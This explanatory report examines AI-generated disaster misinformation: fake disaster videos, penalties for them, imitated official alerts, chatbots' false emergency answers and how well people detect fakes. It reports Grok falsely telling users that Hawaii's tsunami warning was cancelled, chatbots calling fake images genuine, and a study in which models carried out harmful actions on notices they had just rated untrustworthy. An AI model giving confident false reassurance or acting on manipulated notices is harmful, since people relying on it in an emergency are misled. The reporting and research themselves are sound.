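Political accounts are usually seen spreading the fakes, and their part in making them is less clear. Nobody knows who made the picture of the girl and the puppy that people used against the US government after Hurricane Helene. Nobody knows who made the clip in the Nepal sabotage story either, which already existed when the X user added a political explanation to it.

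There is limited evidence that state-linked groups make this content. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) reports that after the 2023 wildfires on Maui, in Hawaii, FEMA saw accounts linked to China spreading rumours that a "weather weapon" had started the fires. The rumour itself was text and didn't require AI, but the New York Times reported at the time that, according to researchers including some at Microsoft, some of the posts carried pictures that appeared to be AI-generated.

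Other people use AI to illustrate real events. On February 2, 2026, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu, in eastern China, fell into a river and killed five people. The next day, a user of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted a clip that supposedly showed the collapse. It got more than 10,000 likes, and a local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of it in a news segment before deleting its post. Annie Lab concluded in *False* (2026) that someone had probably used AI to generate the clip from a photograph of the bridge under construction. Lead Stories found that an X user had posted the AI clip of the village street while expressing hope that everyone in the Nepal flood would be rescued safely.

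Some false content exaggerates a real event. On June 12, 2026, a little plaster fell off at a Shanghai metro station. A 50-year-old woman who read about it online used AI to make a video of a large part of a station ceiling collapsing, and police said she did it for online traffic, according to 930老友记's *警方辟谣上海地铁顶部大面积坠落* (2026). The person who makes the content isn't always the one who profits from it. That October, a blogger in Sichuan surnamed Qiu asked in a video why a building had suddenly collapsed. According to the Chinese outlet Cover News (2026), Qiu's daughter had made the picture with AI, and the police punished Qiu, who had posted it for views.

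### Penalties

Nearly all the documented penalties for AI disaster fakes come from China. In 2023, police in Gansu detained a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to write news of a train crash that never happened, one of the first cases under China's rules on deepfakes (Hamilton, 2023, *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*). Fabricating or knowingly spreading false reports of disasters can bring up to seven years in prison in serious cases, according to Sixth Tone. In lesser cases, police can order a few days of administrative detention without a trial.

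Chinese police used both criminal and administrative measures in 2026. They took "criminal compulsory measures", a term that covers anything from bail to arrest, over the fake collapse of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge, which appeared just before the May holiday and led worried tourists to phone the site. The woman who made the Shanghai metro video got administrative detention. So did a 60-year-old man in Shanghai who made an AI video of a woman falling from a building during a typhoon, as 第一现场's *60岁男子用AI造谣台风天女子坠楼被拘* (2026) reported in August. During the July floods, authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others over AI-generated disaster content, according to OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026). The OECD summary, which was written by software, also attributes panic and disrupted emergency work to this content but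 gives no example of either.

Chinese police also punish people for spreading false content when no AI is involved. 中华网's *网民制作发布汛情虚假视频被刑拘 扰乱公共秩序受罚* (2026) describes three cases. In the same floods, police detained a man for seven days for editing together flood videos from other places and captioning them as Jiande, in Zhejiang. A person in Guangxi also got seven days, for inventing a city-wide power cut, a rumour that set off panic buying. A man in Hubei got three days for repeating, without checking, something he had overheard about a missing nine-year-old, in a video that had about 8,000 views. After a landslide in Chongqing on July 17, police publicised three more rumour cases, which China's official rumour-refuting platform (2026) reprinted. One person had called the landslide an earthquake, another had moved it to a different district, and two others had blamed a fireworks warehouse.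 The police did not mention AI in any of them.

China has also required AI content to be labelled as AI-made since September 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). But a visible mark doesn't always stop a false story. In July 2026, a video of a bus hanging off the Nansha Bridge in Guangdong had the Doubao chatbot's watermark in its corner, and the rumour-refuting platform still had to explain that no such accident had happened.

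The United States has no general law against false disaster claims. Its federal hoax statute covers false reports of certain crimes, such as bombings, so it doesn't cover an invented flood. The Federal Communications Commission forbids broadcasters to air a report of a catastrophe that they know is false if it foreseeably causes substantial public harm, but that rule doesn't apply to a person posting on X. Some states have broader laws. In New York, it is a misdemeanour to circulate a warning of a catastrophe or emergency, knowing it is false, when this is likely to alarm the public. Even so, a man who tweeted during Hurricane Sandy that the stock exchange had flooded faced no charges, although a city councillor asked prosecutors to consider them.

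Japan relies on an ordinary offence, obstructing someone's business by deception, which carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Police used this charge to arrest the man who made up the story of the escaped lion, because the calls had disrupted the zoo's work, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2017. The offence requires a victim whose work the lie has disrupted, so a fake picture of a flooded street, which may alarm thousands of people without stopping anyone in particular from working, would be much harder to prosecute.

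### The free-speech objection

Laws like China's let officials decide what is true when they know least, and punish people whose reports embarrass them. In the best-known example, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, in January 2020 for telling colleagues about a SARS-like illness that turned out to be Covid-19. Later that month the country's Supreme People's Court published an article conceding that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour". The same problem arises in a flood. Rescuers want residents to pass on what they have heard about missing neighbours, but someone who has read about the man in Hubei who was detained for three days may keep quiet.

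The usual reply is to punish only people who know a claim is false and can foresee serious harm from it. American courts already lean this way. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and six of the nine justices agreed that the Constitution protects at least some lies. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer noted that laws against lies about crimes or catastrophes tend to require proof that substantial public harm was foreseeable or very likely.

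AI makes it easier to prove that the maker of false content knew it was false, since a person who typed a description of a collapsing building into a generator knows the footage isn't real. It is still as hard to prove that people who share the content knew. A rule requiring such knowledge would still have covered Zhang and Chen, but not the man in Hubei and, most likely, not the television station in Inner Mongolia.

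## Can AI-made warnings pass for official ones?

A false warning can reach people in three ways. Someone can send it through the real alert system, either by mistake or after breaking in. Someone without access can imitate an official message and post it on social media. Or someone can invent a forecast without claiming that it comes from an official. These can look much the same in a screenshot. Generative AI makes imitations and invented forecasts quick and cheap to produce, but it does little to help someone get into the alert system, because the system checks who the sender is rather than how convincing the message looks.

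### How officials send a genuine alert

In the United States, only officials whose agency has FEMA's authorisation can put a message into the national gateway. FEMA also requires them to write and submit a practice alert every month, which is not sent to the public. FEMA does not review, change or approve the text of real alerts, so their accuracy depends on the person sending them. In 2018, for example, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert through the normal channel, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

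Phone users can turn off most alerts in their settings, but not national ones, according to Fortune (2021). Broadcast alerts vary more than those on phones. According to Scott County, Iowa's *Emergency Alert System (EAS)*, a message can include on-screen text and a recorded voice. Stations must carry certain tests and national messages, but each has its own policy on whether to air other alerts. Inquisitr's *FEMA and FCC will test emergency alerts for about one minute* (2026) describes the sound that introduces a broadcast alert as two tones played at once. Anyone can copy that sound from a recording, so hearing it in a social media video doesn't show that the warning is official.

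Britain's system, launched in 2023, works in much the same way. Only the emergency services and the government departments, agencies and public bodies that deal with emergencies can send an alert. Mobile masts in the affected area broadcast it to every compatible phone, which makes a siren-like sound for about ten seconds. In December 2024 about three million people in Wales and south-west England got one for Storm Darragh. The system doesn't use phone numbers, so a "government alert" that arrives as an ordinary text message didn't come through it.

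Good writing or a realistic picture would not get a stranger into either country's system. A stranger needs an official's login or a way to break in, and people broke in before generative AI existed. In February 2013, hackers got into the alert equipment of KRTV, a television station in Montana, and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then told stations to change the factory passwords on such equipment.

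Phones are also exposed because they don't check the digital signature that the gateway puts on an alert. They display whatever a nearby cell tower broadcasts in the right format. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder used their own radio transmitters to make phones show a fake presidential alert, and calculated that four small transmitters could reach nearly everyone in a 50,000-seat stadium. The radio equipment is the hard part of this attack, since anyone can write the text.

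AI could make a break-in easier, for example by writing an email that tricks an official into giving up a password or by finding a flaw in a station's software, but someone would still have to break in.

### Invented storms and tremors

The AI-made warnings that fact-checkers have described in most detail don't claim to come from any agency. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), published on September 16, covers Facebook posts that announced ground shaking in one American state after another. A typical post had a satellite-style map with the main roads and cities marked, a few bullet points and a reminder to stay alert. The captions followed a template, with little changed except the state and its cities.

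Part of that template reads like gossip ("Some blamed thunder. Some blamed construction.") and part like a press release. In the official-sounding part, authorities are investigating the cause and "have not confirmed a statewide event". That wording makes the post hard to refute, because a reader who finds no official record of the earthquake has already been told that officials haven't confirmed it.

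Two days later, a second guide, also titled *Prebunk* (2026), described storm posts built the same way. One showed a map of Indiana, hundreds of miles from the sea, under what looked like a hurricane. A Florida post showed a storm when forecasters weren't predicting a hurricane. Other posts warned Texans of a "Texas Express" and people in New Jersey of a storm from an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that can bring heavy rain.

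The storm posts imitate the parts of a real warning that are easiest to copy. They list hazards such as flash floods, fallen trees and power cuts, and name the state's main cities. They also give standard safety advice, such as charging devices and never driving through standing water. Readers who check this advice will find that it matches what agencies recommend.

The storm posts leave out the time and the sender, both of which a complete warning needs. Leaving out the time helps the poster, because an undated warning never expires and Facebook can keep showing it for weeks. The missing time can also help readers spot the fake, since a forecaster who knows a storm is coming also knows roughly when.

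The posts have other giveaways. They leave out the storm's path through neighbouring states, though real storms cross state lines. Several of the earthquake maps are squashed from east to west, apparently to fit an upright phone screen. One post, from a page called Life In Kentucky, carried an AI label. The clearest sign is that people in other states are getting the same text, but someone who sees only their own state's version can't notice this.

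The pages have names such as Life In Indiana and Massachusetts Life, which make them look like community noticeboards. Life In Indiana posted both a tremor report and the hurricane map. Lead Stories calls the posts "AI slop" made to go viral, which fits the financial motive behind many other disaster fakes.

Nobody seems to have documented a resident who left home or called an emergency line because of one of these posts. The storm advice was to charge phones and bring in garden chairs, which would have done little harm. The greater risk is probably that people will overlook real warnings among posts that use the same words and similar maps.

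### Fake officials

Faking a particular official is harder, because people know what their president looks and sounds like. The best-documented attempts come from wars. Beaty (2025) lists three in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*. In 2022, a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy urging Ukrainians to surrender. It appeared after hackers got into the website of the Ukrainian news channel Ukraine 24. In 2023, hackers broke into broadcasts in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border and aired a bogus announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin. In May 2025, during a standoff between India and Pakistan, a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media.

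The Zelenskyy video imitated his usual appearances, at a lectern in a military-style shirt, but viewers noticed that his head looked too big and his voice too deep. He soon posted his own video denying it. The Putin broadcast imitated a wartime address to the nation and included an evacuation order, so it fully counted as a fake alert. The Kremlin said it was a hack. Nobody seems to have documented people surrendering or fleeing because of either one.

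In both cases AI could produce the face or the voice, but the fakers also needed a hacked channel. People were likely to take the message seriously because it appeared where they expected real news. The Pakistani recording did not appear on a hacked channel, but Beaty worries that posts like it could have raised the risk of escalation before anyone debunked them.

Fakes of this kind also appear in natural disasters, though the known examples are milder. Some AI visuals from the Los Angeles fires showed officials or public figures making invented statements, but these weren't necessarily warnings. The AI-generated newscasts about Hurricane Melissa imitated television news rather than the government. A forwarded voice message in a mayor's cloned voice would be harder to detect, since there would be no picture to examine and, in a power cut, no easy way to look for the original.

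Chatbots can also misreport real alerts without imitating them. For example, X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025 had been cancelled.

### The "secret emergency" of November 2026

In September 2026 FEMA and the FCC announced a nationwide test of the broadcast alert system for November 17. Federal law requires such a test at least every three years. In the week before the test, Microsoft's services failed, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights for several hours and several large banks had technical problems. Federal officials said they had found no evidence that the failures were connected. Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026) describes how people online combined the failures and the test into a story of a coming catastrophe and urged one another to store food, water and medicine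 for 90 days.

FEMA replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here". James (2026), in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today’s Emergency Alert Test*, pointed out that the test didn't go to phones. It only interrupted radio and television for about a minute.

Two imitations of President Trump circulated with the rumours. One was a supposed post on Truth Social, his social network, which an X user shared on November 14. Its author copied Trump's use of capital letters and his usual sign-off, "Thank you for your attention to this matter". The text urged Americans to store 90 days of supplies, withdraw their cash and prepare for internet and phone failures. Lead Stories found no trace of it on Trump's account or a site that archives his posts. The text also thanked a woman by name for "sounding the alarm" for months, which is odd in an urgent national warning. Nothing shows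 that AI wrote it, and someone who had read a few of Trump's posts could have written it.

The other imitation was a TikTok video of Trump announcing the blackout in the White House press briefing room. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found the original footage. In it, from November 9, Trump talked about the war with Iran and the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among other things, and announced no blackout. The account that posted the fake used it to persuade people to buy cryptocurrency before the power went out, and had posted other altered videos of Trump. Fact-checkers at Snopes found similar videos on Facebook and Instagram. Because the briefing room was real, a viewer who examined the picture for errors might have found few, but comparing the video with the original showed that it was fake.

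AI was probably used to make these videos. Making Trump announce a blackout in genuine footage requires replacing his words, which voice-cloning software does easily. But the evidence is thin. PolitiFact called the videos manipulated and the Associated Press called one fabricated, though an editor can manipulate or fabricate a video without AI. PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026), a republished PolitiFact article, has "artificial intelligence" among its topic tags, which suggests AI was used but doesn't confirm it.

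AI played a smaller part in the rumours as a whole. In ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026), the Associated Press reports that some of the English-language blackout claims began with a fabricated Trump video. Spanish-language versions relied more on real events abroad, which people presented as proof that blackouts were coming to their own countries. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed more than 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles from the week before the test, which had over 95 million views in total. They spread furthest when mainstream and clickbait outlets promoted them under alarming headlines, which the articles themselves often contradicted.

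The rumours also drew on true stories about preparedness. The Pentagon was considering a rule that large bases should be able to run for 90 days without outside help, and the British government had just advised households to keep three days of supplies. Someone who looked up either story would have found it in reputable news outlets.

Similar rumours circulated before people had these tools. In 2017 a Facebook video claimed that a Pentagon communications drill would shut down the power grid with an electromagnetic pulse (Johnston, 2017, *Fake Rumors Predicted Nationwide Power Outage*, NPR). Before the national test of October 2023, people claimed that the signal would activate nanoparticles in their bodies. The 2026 rumours would very likely have spread without AI too, because so many real failures happened in one week.

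It isn't clear how many people acted on these warnings. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Americans that they didn't need to stockpile, but nobody seems to have measured whether they bought extra food or emptied their bank accounts. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami, told States Newsroom, in an article republished by Raw Story, that viral posts aren't evidence of a wider change in belief and that most conspiracy theories fade. The 2023 rumour raises a more specific concern, because Fortune (2023) reported that some social media users planned to turn off their phones on the day of the test. Anyone who did so would have missed any real alert.

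## Do chatbots give false information in emergencies?

Yes, chatbots give false information in emergencies, even when nobody intends it. In the best-documented case, Grok falsely reassured X users during the Pacific tsunami of July 2025.

### Grok and the tsunami

An earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on July 29. By 2:43 p.m. the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii and forecast waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours, according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii.

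The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a reprint of a report by the news site SFGATE, quotes an answer from Grok that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves". The answer ended with "Hawaii is safe". In fact, the waves didn't reach the islands until later that evening, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., when the center downgraded it to an advisory. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency gave the all-clear in a July 30 news release, *All Clear* (2025).

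Readers had little reason to doubt the answer, which named the right agency and gave an exact time and a reason. Grok repeated the claim to several users and cited sources that didn't support it. But users asking about the same warning could get opposite answers within minutes. Four minutes after the post about 3:23 p.m., Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were "ongoing" and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

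The false answer doesn't seem to have been properly corrected. Users complained and posted screenshots, and Grok replied to one of them, "We'll improve accuracy," but most people who had read the original claim would not have seen that reply. X didn't answer SFGATE's questions. The error is well established, but the tsunami did no major damage and the coverage doesn't identify anyone who stayed near the shore because of Grok, so the error's effect is unclear.

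Users reported similar mistakes in Google's AI overviews, the generated summaries that often appear above search results, but the evidence for these is weaker. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong" but had added "+ai" to the search, which prompts Google to show an overview, so ordinary searchers may not have seen the same thing. Google replied that Search updates quickly and now shows a dedicated alert feature to people looking up the tsunami.

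Beaty notes that AI-generated tsunami videos were spreading at the same time. Someone on their phone that evening could have seen both a fake video of a flooded coastline and a false all-clear.

### Why a live emergency is hard for a chatbot

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date. It has no information about later events, such as a warning issued an hour ago, unless software supplies it. If the model isn't connected to an alert feed, it gets no error message showing that something is missing, a failure that Fadurudeen (2026) calls "silent absence" in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*. The model still produces a plausible answer, and that answer is often calm, probably because most places have no warning on most days.

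Grok has a different weakness, because it can draw on live posts. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true. Michigan Public (2025) describes an analysis by the DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, of more than 100,000 posts in which people asked Grok about the first three days of the Israel-Iran war. Grok drew on X's community notes to check claims, which made its answers more consistent, but it still contradicted itself. In the first hour of a disaster, there are few notes and many rumours. It is unclear from reporting on the tsunami where Grok got 3:23 p.m. It may have made up the time, misread a genuine post or repeated a false one.

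A model can also rate a message as suspicious and then act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 invented notices, such as payment demands and false changes of time or place, on topics including disaster relief. Each model rated how credible a notice was, and then a user asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

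Four of the five models were fairly small and open. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, was the hardest to fool, and a short warning in its instructions cut its harmful actions from 29% to 7%. But the warning also cut its correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%, and an assistant that fails to act on about half of them wouldn't be much use in a flood.

### The replay study

Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built Stormwise, an assistant that advises people on preparing for severe weather. While testing it in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning, he compared it with a stripped-down version that received only the season and the current conditions. The stripped-down version stated that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

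To find out how often this happens, he recorded real alerts and replayed them. From October 19 to 23, 2026, his program checked 67 cities every ten minutes and saved any official alerts and the current weather. He built 117 cases from the recordings, 69 of which had an active alert, mostly for coastal hazards, floods or bad air, with a few for thunderstorms, winter weather and fog. Another 32 were American locations with no alert, and 16 were places abroad that the Weather Service doesn't cover.

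Fadurudeen ran every case through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five setups, which differed in the model's instructions and in whether it received the alerts. He then read and sorted all 342 answers to the cases with an active alert, without seeing which setup had produced each one. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

| Version | Received alerts | Instructions | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm with no alert | Moderate or higher alarm with no alert |
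|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormwise as built | Yes | Its own | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts | No | Neutral | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an order to admit that it can't see live alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Plain question | No | None | 0 of 69 | Not scored | Not scored |

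The last version of the model responded to every plain question by asking what the user was preparing for and gave no guidance, so its result of zero is not a success.

When the model wasn't given the alerts, more than a third of its 69 answers were falsely reassuring, compared with none when it was. The samples are small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 50% without alerts and as high as 5% with them. No answer said outright that there was no alert, as the one in Tucson had. The falsely reassuring answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. Another 19 answers without alerts discussed the wrong hazard and 7 played the alert down, but Fadurudeen didn't count either as false reassurance. The remaining 17 dealt properly with the hazard the alert was about.

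Instructing a chatbot to admit what it couldn't see did not reduce false reassurance. With the instruction, it admitted its blind spot in 12 answers but gave false reassurance in 31, slightly more than without it, though chance could explain the difference. In earlier research that Fadurudeen cites, a similar instruction cut agents' false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. The tools in that research failed visibly, which may matter, but he has no firm explanation for the contrast.

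Even when supplied with the alerts, the model with neutral instructions still raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases where no alert was active, although it rated 27 of these as minor. Stormwise's instructions include a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding only that sentence to the neutral instructions cut the alarms from 28 to 10. When it was removed from Stormwise's full instructions, the model raised only one alarm in 32 cases, so something else in them must also reduce false alarms, but Fadurudeen hasn't identified what.

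It isn't clear whether false alarms do much harm by teaching people to ignore later warnings. Fadurudeen cites researchers who surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

The study has serious limits. Fadurudeen was the only rater, and he was rating a product he had built and entered in a competition with prize money. He first used a simple yes-or-no label and found false reassurance in 6 of Stormwise's 66 answers. He then wrote a scheme with seven categories, and the count fell to 0. He discloses this and applied the scheme to every answer, but a second rater might have disagreed. Even the earlier figure, 9%, is far below the rate without alerts.

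The other big gap is that the study has little or no data on the emergencies where a false answer would do the most harm. None of the alerts had the Weather Service's highest severity, "extreme", and almost none were for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or wildfires. The computer that recorded the alerts was asleep 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. The study also didn't score whether the advice was any good.

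The 37.7% figure describes one model in one product with no access to alerts, whereas popular chatbots can often search the web. It therefore doesn't estimate how often people who ask a commercial chatbot about a storm get false reassurance. Grok could read posts on X and still gave wrong information about the tsunami, so live access helps only if the model finds the official alert and uses it.

Fadurudeen found two practical faults in Stormwise. It failed to answer in three of the alert cases, probably because its longest answers came close to a fixed length limit, and a user would have got no guidance. It also doesn't check whether an alert is a test, so it could show a test to users as real. All ten tsunami warnings in an early version of his dataset were test messages, which he noticed only because the model had identified one as a test.

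False warnings have also spread without chatbots. In February 2018, people along the US East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean got tsunami warnings on their phones after a routine National Weather Service test. The agency told Fortune (2018) that at least one private company had released the test as an official warning. AccuWeather, a forecasting company whose users received the warning, blamed the agency, saying it had coded the message as genuine. If AccuWeather was right, even software that checks whether an alert is a test would have passed it on.

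### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

People also ask chatbots to check pictures, and the chatbots sometimes call fake pictures real and real ones fake. After a stabbing attack on a train in England on November 1, 2025, for example, one widely shared image showed a man lying bleeding in a carriage that had stopped at Huntingdon. The writing on the uniforms was garbled, and the seats were the wrong style for that train. An account that posted the image appeared to confirm that it was made with AI.

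Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Grok told a user a fake image of the Huntingdon train attack "appears to be a genuine photo" and matched eyewitness accounts. The AI overview in Google Lens, a picture-search tool, called the image a still from a BBC report and linked to an article that didn't contain it. In further searches, the overview identified the same image as a still from the television drama *Trigger Point* and as a police training exercise. Lens also matched a fake video from inside a carriage to the attack, although OpenAI's Sora watermark flashes up in the clip.

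Several of these false answers included correct details about the attack, so the software probably finds news about an event that resembles the picture and then describes the news. A match with the news is poor evidence that a picture is real, because people make fakes that fit the news.

Grok repeated its verdict when someone pointed out that ChatGPT had called the image AI-generated, but it later acknowledged to another user that the image was AI-generated. Google told Full Fact that users could report errors with a thumbs-down button.

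Lens had done much better with the pictures from the Afghan earthquake because its label there relied on the SynthID watermark. An AI overview is generated text, so the app can give a well-founded verdict on one picture and an invented one on the next.

Testing suggests that these errors weren't isolated. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), working for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, showed three chatbots videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with no watermarks. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. ChatGPT did barely better than Grok, even though OpenAI also makes ChatGPT.

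In the other test, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten real pictures by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, and where and when it was taken. All seven failed to identify the pictures' origins correctly, according to RNZ (2025). The Columbia Journalism Review article about the test warns that such tools often go wrong in natural disasters. That is plausible, but a test with ten news photographs can't measure how often it happens.

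Chatbots could do as much harm by calling real pictures false as by confirming fake ones. PolitiFact found that in June 2025, Grok linked two new photographs of troops in Los Angeles to the 2021 American evacuation of Afghanistan. The same mistake about a photograph of a broken levee would give people a reason to ignore the picture.

Full Fact has checked chatbots more regularly since February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They recorded errors such as chatbots describing a fake council poster as official and AI-generated political banners as real. The timing makes this a fair test of what happens in a disaster, because people ask questions in the first hours, before chatbots can find a published fact-check.

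### Mistakes in agencies' own AI tools

Government agencies have also published AI-generated errors. These can be more convincing than fakes posted by strangers because they appear on the accounts and websites people use to check information.

The National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and weaker gusts at "Whata Bod", neither of which exists. The agency confirmed to Mellen, for the Washington Post story *'Whata Bod'*, that a local office had used AI to create the base map. The post went up on a Saturday and came down on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. The winds were mild, so the mistake probably did little harm, but in a serious storm people need to find their own town on the map. The agency doesn't prohibit AI in material for the public, though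 it says such use isn't common.

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager published a graphic he had made with a chatbot, showing where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the Alabama coast. The graphic was inaccurate and overstated the danger. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports the incident second-hand, from Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama and heard about it from a meteorologist. Myers said the manager wanted local people to focus on the risk to the county and the chatbot did what he wanted.

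Bittle writes that most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other specialists think many state and local staff already use it. Nobody knows how many of their graphics and messages contain mistakes.

California's fire agency, Cal Fire, put a chatbot on its website. The California governor's office's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025) promised "near-real-time emergency information". The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that when reporters asked the chatbot that June whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, it gave a figure of 50% from June 10, six days earlier. Firefighters had contained 85% of the fire when they asked. The answer gave its date, and the reporters didn't class any of the chatbot's answers as incorrect.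 The old figure understated how much of the fire was contained, but if a fire had been spreading, an old figure would have made it look smaller than it was.

The chatbot's answers also depended on wording. A question about an "evacuation kit" produced a list of supplies, but one about a "go bag" didn't. A team of about four people had tested the chatbot before its launch with questions they expected the public to ask.

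The chatbot also couldn't provide information about evacuation orders. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to, and said that for a fire with no orders, it should reply that none seem to apply. That would be a good answer if the chatbot had just checked the current orders, but it could falsely reassure people if the information were six days old. Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant tell the user whether it found no alert or didn't check.

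## Can people or software recognise AI-generated disaster content?

People and software are both poor at recognising AI-generated disaster content from the picture or words alone. In a test built from crisis footage, reviewers recognised about 60% of the AI-generated clips and wrongly called 23% of the real ones fake. Detectors scored close to chance on the same clips, and other researchers got similar results with short disaster posts. Checking where and when a scene was filmed and who first posted it is more reliable, but people in a disaster may not have time for it.

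### People watching crisis clips

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test set called RA-Bench from 675 public videos of real events. Of these, 75 showed storms, wildfires, earthquakes or floods, and the rest covered wars, transport accidents, political meetings, concerts and other events that people might have reason to fake. The researchers cut 1,830 short clips from the videos and gave the first frame of each, with a written description, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 AI versions. These fakes resemble what someone could make by giving a generator a real photograph of a flooded street and having it invent what happened next.

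Twenty university students then judged the clips without sound, captions or account names. Three of them saw each clip and chose between "real", "generated" and "uncertain". They correctly identified 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real ones. They labelled 22.8% of the real clips as generated and were uncertain about the remaining 5.3%.

Individual results varied widely around the averages, with one reviewer catching 87.5% of the generated clips and another only 18.8%. Reviewers caught 75.8% of the clips from the generator that was easiest to detect and 40.7% from the hardest. Two more reviewers then checked the generated clips that had fooled all three people in the first group, and 633 clips fooled all five.

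These rates may not apply to a real social media feed. Each student judged roughly 2,700 clips, about nine in ten of them AI-generated, which could make anyone suspicious. People on social media also see captions, account names and comments, any of which can help or mislead them.

A smaller study of 87 people who did not work in AI or video production produced a similar overall figure. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed them 36 silent clips, half real and half AI-generated, none of which showed disasters. The viewers were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For text-to-video clips, which are generated from a written description alone, they were right only 43% of the time, so they mistook these clips for real footage more often than not. They recognised 64% of the real clips overall, but only about 48% of the real footage of natural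 scenery, the closest thing in the study to a video of a flood or a wildfire.

The 43% figure comes from six clips, all made with one generator, so another six could easily give a different result. Clips that started from a still image were the easiest to spot in this study, at 79%, but RA-Bench's reviewers caught 60.3% of its fakes, all of which also started from a still image. The generator and scene probably matter at least as much as the generation method.

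People call some real clips fake, and they would call a perfect fake "fake" just as often, so their accuracy on fakes would not fall to zero. In *DF26* (2026), another benchmark of fake video, participants called 24.0% of the real clips fake and recognised 25.2% of the clips from the hardest generator, which means they practically could not tell that generator's output from real footage.

Neither RA-Bench nor the viewer study covered sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, so people may struggle to recognise a forwarded voice message that fakes a mayor's voice. However, according to the same report, fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than fakes in text or audio alone.

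Groups do somewhat better than individuals. On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, some users post a picture or clip whose origin they already know and challenge others to guess it. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, found that the forum's collective guess was right for 72.3% of 285 such posts. The forum missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items and called 55 of the 166 real ones AI-generated. Over the year of the study, its users became more likely to mistake real items for AI-generated ones. People post there because an item is hard to judge, so the forum might do better on ordinary pictures.

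### What a verdict of "generated" is worth

The false alarms matter more than they seem to, because most of what people see is probably real. Suppose that one clip in ten in someone's feed is AI-generated, and that this person judges clips as well as the RA-Bench reviewers did. Out of 1,000 clips, they would correctly call about 60 of the 100 generated clips generated (60.3%), but they would also call about 205 of the 900 real clips generated (22.8%). About 77% of the 265 clips they thought were generated would be real.

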